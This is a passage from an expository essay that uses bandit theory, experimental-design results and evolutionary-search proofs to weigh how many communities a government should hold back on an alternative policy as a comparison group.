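A fall in A's results at least alerts the authority, but an improvement in B would go unnoticed. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, study options whose values stay fixed for long periods and then change abruptly. Under certain conditions, they prove that

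regret with a change ≥ C × T / regret without a change

where C depends on the options. A rule that loses very little in a stable world therefore loses a lot in a changing one. UCB's regret in a stable world grows only with the logarithm of T, because it tries inferior options less and less often. If a neglected option becomes the best between two of these trials, the results of the option in use stay the same, so nothing prompts another trial. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, a stable-world regret of log T (about 9) implies a regret of about 1,090 after a change. A rule that explores enough to have a regret of √T (100) in a stable world could keep its regret near 100 in both.

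Garivier and Moulines recommend forgetting old results, either by giving them less weight or by using only the most recent ones. An option that has not been tried for a long time then counts as almost unknown, so the rule tries it again. In one of their simulations, the first option succeeds 50 percent of the time throughout. The third succeeds 40 percent of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Ordinary UCB switched to the third option quickly but took very long to switch back, because after 2,000 rounds at 90 percent, an average takes another 8,000 rounds at 40 percent to fall to 50 percent, and only 5,000 rounds were left. The two rules that forget old results returned to the first option much sooner.

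Forgetting has a cost too, since an estimate from fewer results is less precise. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, calculate the best possible compromise. They add up the largest change in any option's average from each round to the next and call the limit on this total the variation budget, V. Even the best rule then has a worst-case regret of order

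(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

compared with √T when nothing changes. If V grows in proportion to T, no rule can keep up, and regret is linear. Their own rule comes close to the optimum by discarding everything it has learned at regular intervals and starting again.

Twenty communities over 50 years give 1,000 rounds. If averages move by two points a year, V is 1, and with two options the regret is about four times as high as it would be if the averages were stable, again ignoring constants. The rule would start over about every 112 rounds, or less than six years, so outcomes that take nine years would arrive after it had discarded the period they belong to. An authority with both long delays and rapid change may never have results that are both complete and current.

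A comparison group eases this problem. The recession uses up part of the variation budget without changing the ranking of A and B, but its effect cancels out when the authority compares communities within the same year.

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, design a rule for choosing among options when results arrive late and conditions may or may not be stable. It starts as successive elimination but keeps trying eliminated options so that it can detect later improvements. The rule repeatedly halves an eliminated option's share of trials while the option performs no better than before, and doubles that share if the option does markedly better. After enough such improvements, it switches to a method for unstable conditions. In policy terms, the comparison group shrinks while results are steady and grows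 back when they are not. The guarantee is weaker than that of Besbes and colleagues because it compares the rule only with the best single option over the whole period, not with the best option at each moment.

### Outcomes that cannot be undone

In a bandit problem, every option stays available after a bad result. In the example, the colleges that B pays for may close once all twenty communities have left B.

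Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyse the similar choice of whether to develop a wilderness when development is irreversible and people will later know more about what the wilderness is worth. They show that the prospect of learning gives preservation an extra value, which they call quasi-option value.

Suppose the authority plans for years 3 to 29 and thinks A is equally likely to keep its gain of three points a year from year 12 or to turn into a loss of five. If adoption is permanent, A gives each community 27 points by the end of year 11 and an expected loss of 18 points over the next 18 years, for a total of 9. The baseline, B, is worth zero, so A looks better. But suppose a neighbouring country keeps A, and its results will show the late effect by year 12. The authority can then stay on B and adopt A in year 12 only if A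 has kept its gain. This plan's expected gain is ½ × 18 × 3 = 27 points, three times that of adopting A at once. The quasi-option value of staying on B is also 27 points, because staying on B would be worth zero without the new information.

If the authority could return to B at any time without loss, it should adopt A in year 3 and switch back in year 12 if necessary, for an expected gain of 54 points. If no other country tried A, the authority would learn nothing about A by waiting. An authority that cannot learn from its neighbours has to try A itself, but it can do so in some communities while the others keep B's colleges open. Those other communities can then provide evidence as a comparison group and also preserve the means to return to B.

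Irreversibility can also be a reason not to explore. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study artificial agents that must learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from its current position. This standard is modest, because an agent caught in a trap meets it by doing as well as the trap allows. Yet they prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they regard as a severe disability.

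The proof assumes that no course of action leads to near-perfect rewards forever. Suppose the agent stops trying some action after a hundred attempts. Its experience so far also fits an environment in which attempt 101 would bring perfect rewards forever. The agent must do well in that environment too, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is 37 percent over 100 attempts and about 0.004 percent over 1,000.

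An exploration floor that never ends has the same weakness. If one community a year tries a policy with a 1 percent risk of permanent ruin, the chance of at least one disaster within 50 years is about 39 percent. The theorem applies most directly when a single trial can ruin everyone, as the release of a harmful organism might. If the damage stays within one community, the people there still suffer it, but the allocator survives and can learn from it.

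Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring once the likely benefit no longer justifies the risk. They also design an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less. The method is only as safe as the mentor, who must avoid dangerous actions but need not be able to recognise them.

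In the year-12 example, the dangerous experiment is adopting A, a policy with a two-year record, in all twenty communities at once. The three communities on B would take no comparable risk, because B has a long record.

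## Calculations of what a comparison group costs and returns

### How the best rules thin the comparison group

The choice of three communities for B was arbitrary. To choose the number deliberately, an authority has to weigh what the held-back communities lose against what everyone may gain from their results. Rules that only minimise regret hold back very few communities.

Robbins returned to the bandit problem in 1985 with Tze Leung Lai. They proved that a rule with low regret on every problem must keep trying an inferior option, but only about ln T / d times in T assignments. Here d is the information distance, which measures how strongly an average result from the inferior option counts against the hypothesis that it is as good as the best one. For options that succeed 50 and 60 percent of the time,

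d = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

With 10,000 assignments, ln T is 9.21, so the inferior option gets about 450 of them, or 4.5 percent. With a million assignments it gets about 680, less than 0.1 percent. The formula holds only in the long run. For 100 assignments, it gives the inferior option 226, which is impossible.

In another example, an authority has 200 communities, and outcomes under the same policy have a standard deviation of 10 points. If one policy is two points worse than the other, d is 2²/(2 × 10²) = 0.02, almost the same as before. If the authority followed the logarithmic schedule for 50 years, it would have about five communities on the worse policy in year 10 and one in year 50. One community is too few to serve as a comparison group when communities on the same policy often differ by ten points.

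An exploration floor of 10 percent would keep 20 communities on the worse policy every year. The loss would be 40 points a year, where a point is one point of outcome in one community for one year, or 2,000 over 50 years. The logarithmic schedule would lose about 920 points over the same period. Over the next 50 years, the floor would lose another 2,000 points and the schedule only about 70.

### What accuracy costs

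Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, prove that no design can have both very low regret and a very accurate estimate of the gap. In the worst case, the estimation error times the square root of regret cannot fall below a constant.

A short calculation gives the reason. If an allocator assigns the inferior option m times and each assignment costs the gap Δ, regret is Δm. With a standard deviation of s, that option's average has a standard error of s/√m. Then

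error × √regret = (s/√m) × √(Δm) = s√Δ

and m cancels out. With a gap of two points and a standard deviation of 10, 100 community-years on the worse policy give a standard error of one point and cost 200 points. Halving the error takes 400 community-years and costs 800.

A better estimator cannot replace trials of the inferior option. The proof in Simchi-Levi and Wang's *Online Appendix for “Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design”* compares two possible worlds that differ only in how bad the inferior option is. The better option gives the same results in both worlds, so an experimenter can distinguish them only by trying the inferior option, and each of those trials adds to regret.

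An allocator can still choose its position on this trade-off. Simchi-Levi and Wang's algorithm tries both options until one is clearly worse, then assigns the worse one with a probability that shrinks as 1/t^α, where t counts assignments. After n assignments, regret is of order n^(1−α) and the error of order n^(−(1−α)/2), ignoring logarithms. With α = 0, that probability is constant and regret grows in proportion to n. With α = ½, the worse option gets about 200 of the first 10,000 assignments and 2,000 of the first million. Each value of α is Pareto optimal, meaning no other design reduces either regret or error without increasing the other.

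In the simulations in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, the optimistic rule UCB had the lowest regret but offers no guarantee of accuracy. When α was high, the average estimate over 1,000 runs was close to the true gap, but single runs varied widely, and an authority gets only one run. The tests were also easy because the better option's worst result always beat the other option's best. The journal version extends the method to outcomes that share a baseline that changes, as in a recession, and to assignment in a few batches, both of which are closer to how governments introduce policies.

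Low regret during a trial can also lead to a worse choice at the end. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, prove that with three or more options, a guarantee of low regret during the trial implies a minimum expected shortfall in the final choice, the measure by which Kasy and Sautmann judge an experiment:

shortfall ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D × regret bound)

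Here Δ is the smallest gap and D depends on the options. The bound holds for at least one ordering of the options, which excludes rules that succeed only because they happen to favour the right one. It arises because a low-regret rule soon stops selecting an option that keeps failing, even if that option is the best one. The shortfall shrinks at best as a power of the number of trials if regret grows only logarithmically, but it shrinks exponentially if the allocator divides trials equally.

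That advantage may not appear when there are few trials. In simulations by Bubeck and colleagues, low-regret rules sometimes made better final choices when the number of trials was small or moderate, and few authorities will run more trials than that. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a compromise called successive rejects, which drops the option with the worst results so far after each phase and divides later trials among the rest. Its final choice is close to the best possible.

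Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Beyond ATE*, reach a more reassuring result for policies fitted to people's characteristics. They find both a fixed randomised trial and pure regret minimisation suboptimal. But their own algorithm achieves the lowest possible order of loss after the rollout, however much weight it gives to regret during the trial. This does not contradict Bubeck and colleagues, probably because some people always lie close to the line where two policies work equally well. No design can classify these people reliably, so they limit how fast the loss can shrink.

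### Two hundred communities

If the authority holds back m of its 200 communities on the policy that looks worse, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

10 × √(1/m + 1/(200 − m))

The error in the estimate is 4.5 points with 5 communities held back, 2.4 with 20 and 1.4 with 100, so going from 5 to 20 communities improves accuracy more than going from 20 to 100.

Further years of results help less when communities differ in lasting ways. If half of the variance comes from lasting differences, ten years of results reduce the standard error for 20 communities from 2.4 to 1.7. If all of the variation were new each year, they would reduce it to 0.7. Researchers can use records from before the policies began to adjust for some of the lasting differences.

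Suppose the authority holds back 20 communities for ten years, at an apparent loss of two points each per year. This costs 20 × 10 × 2 = 400 points. If their policy is in fact five points better, assume a 50 percent chance that the authority discovers this. The other 180 communities then switch and gain five points a year for 40 years, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 180 × 40 × 5 = 18,000 points. Holding back pays if the probability that the policy is five points better exceeds 400/18,000, or about 2.2 percent. In general,

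break-even probability = (m × Y × c) / ((N − m) × H × g × q)

where N is the number of communities, Y the years of holding back, c the apparent yearly loss, H the years of later gain, g the true advantage and q the chance of discovery.

The 50 percent is close to what a standard significance test would give. Suppose the authority uses only the tenth year's results, because late effects take that long to appear, and switches only if the held-back group leads by at least 1.96 standard errors. It would then switch 56 percent of the time if the group's true advantage were five points, but only 13 percent of the time if it were two points.

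| Change to the example | Cost | Expected gain if the other policy is better | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 18,000 | 2.2% |
| Gains last 10 years instead of 40 | 400 | 4,500 | 8.9% |
| Chance of discovery is 10 percent | 400 | 3,600 | 11% |
| Apparent loss is 10 points a year | 2,000 | 18,000 | 11% |
| Advantage is 2 points, so the chance of discovery is 13 percent | 400 | 1,900 | 21% |

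A small advantage raises the threshold both because it is worth less and because it is harder to detect. For comparison, after the first year, the results from the twelve towns left about a 16 percent chance that the longer school day was better, though not necessarily by five points.

The rule is too rough for choosing the size of the comparison group. It counts a loss even when the held-back communities have the better policy, and it leaves out both their gains and the risk that a lucky result makes the authority switch to a worse policy. The next table accounts for all three, assuming that the other policy is either five points better or two points worse.

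| Communities held back | Chance of discovery | Break-even probability | Expected net gain if the probability is 5% | Expected net gain if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 2.8% | 190 | 600 |
| 20 | 56% | 1.8% | 760 | 1,960 |
| 100 | 94% | 4.5% | 230 | 2,460 |

Holding back five communities sacrifices little, but it rarely reveals a better policy and more often produces a false alarm. At a probability of 5 percent, holding back 20 communities is the best of the three options. At 10 percent, holding back half the country does better than holding back 20 communities.

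These figures still depend on assumptions that favour holding back. The calculation counts later gains as much as immediate losses, and discounting both at 3 percent a year doubles the simple threshold from 2.2 to 4.4 percent. It assumes that switching is free and immediate, that the gap never changes, and that nobody invents a third policy that makes both obsolete. It also treats a point lost in a held-back community as equal to a point gained elsewhere, which residents of the held-back community may dispute. However, it leaves out one benefit of holding back, the ability to explain a sudden fall in outcomes.

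The least certain input is the probability that the chosen policy is five points worse than the alternative. An authority that has just chosen the policy may put that probability at 1 percent or at 10 percent, and the calculation gives opposite answers for those two values.

### A trial followed by a rollout

Instead of holding communities back for years, an authority can run one trial and then give everyone else the winner. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, calculate the best size for such a trial in marketing. If N customers are available, s is the standard deviation of individual outcomes and σ the standard deviation of the options' true averages in past experience, the best number for each of two options is

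n = √(N/4 × (s/σ)² + (¾ × (s/σ)²)²) − ¾ × (s/σ)²

For a website with 100,000 expected visitors and priors from 2,101 earlier tests, the test should show each version to 2,284 visitors. A conventional significance test would need 18,468 for each. The smaller test picks the worse page 10 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent for the conventional test, but still yields 476 more clicks in total because fewer visitors see the worse page during the test. Most of its mistakes also lose few clicks, since they happen when the pages are nearly equal. Thompson sampling, which updates after every visitor, would gain only another 136 clicks.

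The best size for a policy trial depends on whether N counts communities or community-years. With s = 10 and σ = 5, the formula gives about 11 communities for each policy if N is 200 communities. But the choice of policy affects those communities for decades. If each community is counted for 50 years, N is 10,000 community-years and the formula gives 97 for each policy, so the authority should put 194 of the 200 communities into a one-year trial. Such a trial is sensible only if one year is long enough to reveal the effects.

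The formula also needs σ, which an authority with few past policies can hardly estimate. A common way to avoid such priors is the minimax rule, which picks the trial size with the smallest worst-case regret. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, show that this rule gives no guidance without limits on both the possible gap and the noise. If the noise could be any size, every trial size has the same worst case. The the answer also depends heavily on the limits chosen. In an example with 200 people and known noise, the minimax trial includes 50 people if the gap is at most 1, and 12 if it could be as large as 10.

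They therefore ask which sizes an authority can rule out whatever the gap and noise. For two options and a normal approximation, a trial of more than a third of the population always has higher regret than a trial of exactly a third. The limit comes from very small gaps. There, the chance of picking the wrong option is about ½ − k√m, where m is the total number in the trial and k depends on the gap and the noise. Half of the trial gets the worse option, so

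regret ≈ Δ × [m/2 + (N − m) × (½ − k√m)] = Δ × [N/2 − k(N − m)√m]

The product (N − m)√m is largest at m = N/3. Larger gaps are easier to detect and need smaller trials.

For 200 communities, the best trial size is at most about 67. With a gap of five points and a standard deviation of 10, it is about 36 by their equation, or 18 for each policy. Counting one period per community, expected regret is about 145 points for a trial of 36, 229 for a trial of 10 and 253 for a trial of 100.

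Kawato and Sakaguchi also ran simulations with data from a large American job-training experiment, where the average gain was $356 and individual earnings had a standard deviation of more than $16,000. In a population of 20,000, running the trial on one third of people led to choosing the worse option 19 percent of the time. Running it on two thirds reduced this to 11 percent but increased overall regret.

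The ceiling of a third applies only when there are two options. With three or more options whose noise differs even slightly, no trial size can be ruled out. Neither paper assigns any value to a comparison group after the rollout.

### Rules that mix learning with use

An authority that wants to keep learning can make most assignments by a low-regret rule and use the rest to improve its estimates. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) studies this approach for packages of measures, such as tutoring combined with free meals. At assignment t, the algorithm picks a package at random with probability 1/(2t^α), and otherwise follows a rule that favours good results. Half of all assignments remain random if α = 0, but only about 100 of the first 10,000 are random if α = ½. Observing the effect of each measure separately, rather than only the package's total, makes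 the estimates more accurate but does not change the order of regret.

In *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026) examine when shifting assignments during a trial improves accuracy. Equal groups are best if the policies' outcomes are equally variable, so adapting can then only add error. But if the standard deviations are 5 and 20, the best division of 200 communities is 40 and 160, which lowers the standard error of the difference from 2.1 to 1.8. An authority that doesn't know the standard deviations has to estimate them in a pilot first. Lin and colleagues prove that the gain in accuracy can outweigh the error added by this estimation, even in trials of modest size.

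They also propose three rules for balancing accuracy against regret. Two of them combine an existing algorithm, such as Thompson sampling, with extra sampling set by a simple formula. Under all three, the joint loss falls as N^(−1/3), the same rate as for someone who knows the options' averages and variances in advance and fixes the allocation accordingly.

Such a rate can arise if the allocator minimises average regret plus standard error, Δm/N + s/√m, where m is the number of assignments to the inferior option and N is the total number of assignments. The best m then grows as N^(2/3). For options that succeed 50 and 60 percent of the time, the best m is about 855 when N is 10,000 and 18,400 when N is a million. The second figure is 27 times what the logarithmic schedule would assign, but the inferior option's share of assignments still falls towards zero as N grows. Only an allocator that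 needs a current comparison every year has a reason to keep that share constant.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) favors flexibility over optimality. Its method works with almost any adaptive design, whereas Simchi-Levi and Wang's guarantee requires their own algorithm. The method also lets researchers choose how quickly to trade efficiency for statistical power. Designers of actual trials have tried other compromises, such as exploration sampling and tempered Thompson sampling.

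Another drawback of adaptive rules is that chance early results can lead to very different allocations in otherwise identical trials. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that, within its model, an allocator can make allocations more reproducible only by accepting more regret. An authority that must justify to a town why it was held back may decide that reproducibility is worth the added regret.

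### When communities affect one another

All these calculations assume that a policy affects only the community that adopts it. Suppose the held-back policy is five points better but also raises outcomes in neighbouring communities by two points. The comparison then shows a lead of only three points. With 20 communities scattered among the 200, the chance of discovery falls from 56 to 25 percent.

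The authority could instead hold back two whole regions of ten communities each, so that most neighbours share a policy. But communities in one region share an economy and a climate, so ten of them provide less information than ten separate places would. If the correlation within regions is 0.1, the standard error rises from 2.4 to 3.2. If grouping removes the spillover completely, the chance of discovery is 34 percent, which is higher than with scattered communities but well below 56 percent.

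Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference*, study the general case, in which every community's policy can affect every other community. The allocator then has to compare complete assignments, of which there are K^N for K policies and N communities. Zhang and Wang prove that in the worst case regret grows in proportion to time until the number of rounds exceeds the number of complete assignments. Two policies and 30 communities give more than a billion assignments, so if each round is a school year, regret could keep growing at this rate for more than a billion years.

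Learning becomes feasible only if the authority can reduce these assignments to a manageable number of exposure patterns. For instance, it might assume that a town's results depend only on its own policy and on whether most of its neighbours share it, or it might require each region to use a single policy. Zhang and Wang prove that the lowest achievable product of the error and the square root of regret grows with the square root of the number of patterns. Five regions with two possible policies each give 32 patterns. This minimum is four times as high with 32 patterns as with two, so reaching the same accuracy can take 16 times the regret.

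Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference*, show a similar trade-off when outcomes follow no fixed distribution, as in an economy with unpredictable shocks. They note that enough variety among communities can allow both low regret and accurate estimates, but that this result requires communities not to affect one another.

The number of patterns is smallest when all communities change policy together, with tutoring everywhere one year and a longer day everywhere the next. Neighbours then always have the same policy, so two policies give only two patterns. But this design leaves no comparison group in any year.

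## Proofs and computer runs from evolutionary search

A bandit problem starts with a given list of options, whereas an evolutionary algorithm creates new options by altering the ones it already has. If it converges too early, it loses the alternatives and any new options it could have created from them.

### How copying the best removes the rest

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random strings of zeros and ones, and scores each one. It then repeats two steps, selection and variation. Selection copies high-scoring candidates and drops low-scoring ones. Variation alters the copies, either by changing a few bits at random (mutation) or by joining parts of two candidates (crossover). If selection removes differences faster than variation adds them, the population soon consists of near copies of one candidate.

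Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated how quickly this happens under selection alone. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws s candidates at random, copies the best of them, and repeats this until it has a new population. A place goes to an inferior candidate only if all s candidates in the draw are inferior. If Q is the share of inferior candidates now, their share in the next generation is therefore Q^s. The takeover time, after which a single best candidate has filled all but one of n places, is about

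(ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

For 100 candidates and tournaments of two, this is (4.61 + 1.53) / 0.69, or about nine generations. The best candidate's share rises from 1 percent to 15 percent after four generations, 47 percent after six and 92 percent after eight. Increasing the population to a million extends the time to only about 24 generations. The same arithmetic would apply to a hundred towns if each compared itself once a year with another town picked at random and copied the better policy.

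Fast takeover can do harm when the best candidate present is not the best one possible. Goldberg and Deb point out that a candidate can win because of a few strong parts and carry weak parts along with it. Similarly, towns that copy a successful tutoring programme may also copy its mediocre reading book. Once the better version of a part has disappeared from the population, only mutation can bring it back, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of bits that must be right together.

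### Islands and the fork

An island model slows takeover by dividing the population into subpopulations, or islands, that evolve separately and occasionally send each other copies of their best candidates. The migration interval is the number of generations between exchanges, and the topology is the pattern of links between islands. With 20 islands, a good candidate can reach every island in one exchange if all the islands are linked to each other, but needs ten if they are linked in a ring.

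Frahnow and Kötzing (2018), in *Ring Migration Topology Helps Bypassing Local Optima*, prove that slow spread of solutions can be an advantage. Their test problem, FORK, scores a string of n bits by its number of ones, with two exceptions. The trap is r zeros followed by n − r ones, which scores n + 1, and the optimum is n − r ones followed by r zeros, which scores n + 2.

A search usually climbs to the string of all ones, which scores n. The trap and the optimum are both r changes away, so the search is equally likely to find either first. If it finds the trap first, it needs 2r changes at once to reach the optimum, because every string in between scores lower. Each bit changes with probability 1/n, so making r particular changes at once takes about n^r attempts, and making 2r takes about n^(2r).

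| Arrangement | Evaluations until every island has the optimum | With n = 100 and r = 2, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| A single search | n^(2r) | 100 million |
| Islands that all exchange with one another | n^(1.5r) | 1 million |
| A ring with rare migration | n^r, times at most log² n | 10,000, times at most about 20 |

When all islands exchange solutions with one another, the first to find the trap can spread it to all the rest in one migration. The trap replaces the string of all ones because its fitness is n + 1 rather than n. No island is then left at the all-ones string, from which the optimum is easy to reach. Rarer migration reduces this risk but also delays the spread of the optimum. If x is the total number of evaluations on all islands between migrations, the chance that the trap spreads first is about n^r/x, and escaping from it takes n^(2r) evaluations. The total is therefore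 roughly n^(3r)/x + x evaluations, which is lowest when x is n^(1.5r).

On a ring, each migration spreads the trap only to neighboring islands. The other islands keep searching from the string of all ones, and when one of them finds the optimum, that solution spreads around the ring and replaces the trap.

A single fork does not require islands, because ten separate searches would all find the trap first in only about one case in a thousand. Separate searches become unlikely to succeed when there are many forks in a row. With ten forks, one search takes the right branch every time in only one case in 1,024. Frahnow and Kötzing leave the proof for chains of forks to future work, but *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) surveys a proof for a similar chain of decisions. In that chain, one large population almost surely takes a wrong branch somewhere,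 and so do separate searches that never communicate. Islands that communicate at the right intervals almost surely find the optimum in about n² generations. Roughly half the islands take the wrong branch at each decision, and copies from the successful islands then replace them.

This works only if migration waits until the wrong branch no longer gives an advantage, because before then islands on the wrong branch can overwrite those on the right one. If a policy's harm appears nine years after adoption, an exchange every two years would come too early. The islands also need time apart after each exchange, so that random changes can make them different again before the next decision.

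In another problem that Sudholt describes, a search must find a route that uses every link in a network of two loops. At the point where the loops meet, it takes a wrong turn with probability 1/3. With five islands and rare migration, the probability that all five take the wrong turn is only 1/243. With frequent migration, the turn taken by the first island to reach that point can spread to the others, which removes almost all the benefit of having several islands.

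Combining different candidates can also produce solutions that mutation alone would take too long to find. Sudholt cites a problem where the score rises until two thirds of the bits are ones, then drops to zero for every string except all ones, which scores highest. Mutation alone would have to change a third of the string at once, which takes exponentially long. Crossover can join the start of a string whose first two thirds are ones to the end of a string whose last two thirds are ones. A search with crossover finds the optimum in at most about n⁴ steps, where n is the length of the string. The proof concerns one population that discards duplicates, but islands are another way to keep such different parents.

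### Where separation or size hurts

On a problem with a single hill, where every improvement leads towards the optimum, isolating islands only delays the spread of better solutions. If communication adds no overhead, islands should therefore share their best solutions as widely and as often as possible.

When the total number of iterations is fixed, adding islands also leaves fewer for each one. *LLEMA* (2025), a paper on a system that searches for new materials, compares one, five and ten islands over 250 iterations, so each island gets 250, 50 or 25. Five islands gave the best balance, because a single island explored too little and ten had too few iterations each to refine what they found.

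Many candidates in one population can even do worse than a single candidate. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2012), in *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms*, prove this for a problem in which the path to the optimum at first scores lower than a dead end. Strings that start with two zeros score more than 2n but lead to the dead end. Strings that start with two ones score between n and 2n until they have (ln n)² more ones in a row, about 48 if n is 1,000. After that they score more than 3n and lead to the optimum.

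A single search has a one-in-four chance of starting from a string that begins with two ones. When it does, it has no higher-scoring rival and usually climbs to the optimum in about n² steps. A large population almost certainly contains some strings that begin with two zeros, and these take over before any other string has enough ones. The population's chance of reaching the optimum within any practical time is therefore close to zero.

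This result is evidence against comparing all attempts at once, but not against making many separate attempts. At least one of twenty independent single searches would succeed about 99.7 percent of the time. A policy that needs years of investment before it produces benefits would face the same danger if policies were ranked nationally after the first year.

### AI systems that search for programs

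Since FunSearch and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, AI systems have used evolutionary search to discover algorithms and mathematical constructions. A language model replaces random mutation by reading an existing program and writing a changed version, which a computer then runs and scores. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve and its open-source counterpart OpenEvolve use separate populations, called islands, because a single population can settle too early on the first program with a high score.

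Many of these systems also keep a diversity archive, usually with MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and difference from other programs, and keeps the best program in each cell. A program with a mediocre score therefore survives if it is the best in its cell. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) combines such an archive with islands and never lets an island's best program migrate, so that it stays unique to that island. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) arranges islands in a ring and passes programs between neighbours only as suggestions, which the AI agent on each island can use or ignore. A federation that publishes results but leaves the choice to its councils works in a similar way.

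Tests that remove or change one component of a system give mixed evidence on whether islands help. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) reports that its system's average score fell to 0.729 without islands and to 0.712 when it always built on the top-scoring programs. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), two islands did slightly better than five at packing circles into a square. Five did better than two at signal processing, but those results varied too much between runs to be sure of the difference.

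The best amount of contact between islands is also unclear. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) raised the probability of combining programs from different islands from zero to one half, the highest value tested, and results improved throughout. This favours frequent mixing, but of programs with separate histories.

Elaborate methods did less well in the largest controlled comparison, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026). It tested 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of a language model and a mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The baseline was a greedy rule that always alters the best program so far. Full OpenEvolve-style procedures, with archives and islands, ranked last and beat the greedy rule on most of the 12 combinations in only 3 percent of resampled comparisons.

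The top procedure followed the greedy rule 80 percent of the time and otherwise altered a random earlier program. It won 91 percent of the resampled comparisons, but that could be luck because so many procedures were tested. The full procedures differed from the greedy rule in several ways besides islands, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of islands. On one problem, versions with a single island also did badly with the two smallest models. All four models were far weaker than today's best models, which may need different procedures.

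Gupta and colleagues also found something like a fork in a real search problem. They ran the same greedy procedure thirty times from the same starting program, and the runs ended in two distinct groups, one high-scoring and one low-scoring. Programs in the low-scoring group typically adjusted their solutions in small steps, while those in the high-scoring group had made a larger change, such as allowing bigger steps.

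Starting with a variety of procedures and narrowing them down later did better on average. With a budget equal to five full runs, Gupta and colleagues started twelve runs with different procedures, kept five after a quarter of the normal run length, two after half and one after three quarters. The average score was 85.8 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for five different procedures run to the end and 84.4 percent for five greedy runs. Scores after a tenth of a run predicted final scores poorly, with rank correlations between 0 and 0.47, but by halfway the correlation exceeded 0.7 in 11 of the 12 combinations. In one combination, cutting seventeen runs to one after the first quarter gave an average of 45 percent, compared with 51 percent with no cuts.

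Forced exploration can also reduce the risk of a poor result. *PACEvolve* (2026) describes a system that periodically returns to an earlier state so that it does not get stuck on its best idea so far when that idea leads nowhere. Over ten runs, this removed the poor results but made the best runs slightly worse, because they had less time to refine good ideas.

### Inferior options as stepping stones

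In evolutionary search, a truly inferior option can be the starting point for something better, whereas in a bandit problem its only value is what the allocator learns from trying it. Some of the procedures that Gupta and colleagues tested account for this by valuing each program at the highest score that it or any of its descendants achieves. A program that scores 60 counts as 90 if its best descendant scores 90.

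Sudholt surveys a proof that low-scoring candidates can reach places that high-scoring ones cannot. The problem has two hills with low ground between them, and the goal is to reach both tops. An ordinary population of modest size gathers on one hill and would take at least a constant multiple of n^n generations to find the other top, where n is the number of bits in each candidate. A method called clearing sets the scores of all but the best few candidates in each region to zero. Selection then no longer keeps the cleared candidates near the top, so they drift across the low ground until one reaches the other hill. The proof requires a large population, at least 225 even for a 30-bit string.

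Suppose tutoring is three points better than a longer school day. Towns that keep the longer day might learn to fit tutoring into the extra hours and do better than they would with either policy alone. An authority that had moved every town to tutoring would first have to restore the longer day, and might never think of combining the two. The break-even calculation for 200 communities counts a gain only if the held-back policy is already better, so it would understate the value of holding back a policy that could do better in combination with another.

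However, a policy can serve as a stepping stone only if towns are free to change it, and changing it makes those towns less useful as a comparison group. If scores fell in the tutoring towns while the longer-day towns were rebuilding their timetable, the authority could not tell how much of the difference between the two groups came from the new timetable. With only two towns on the longer day, it would have to choose which purpose matters more.

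These proofs don't show that policies have forks or hidden second hills, because researchers designed the test problems to contain them. The program searches concern code and mathematics. Even the ring needs about 10,000 evaluations in the FORK example. A computer can score thousands of candidates without harming anyone, but twelve towns provide only 120 town-years in a decade. If reading policies form a single hill, on which each small improvement leads towards the best programme, towns on a separate path would just get there later.

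## Models of communities that copy each other

An authority can order some towns to follow a different policy. If every town chooses for itself, how much policies vary depends on what councils learn from each other and how readily they copy it. Governments do copy each other. Strumpf (2002) recounts in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* that ten American states adopted California's 1931 fair-trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

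### Shared results and early agreement

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) asks how much scientists should know about each other's results. In his example, four medical researchers are 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent confident that a new treatment is better than an old, well-understood one. Each uses the treatment that seems better, so only the last two try the new one.

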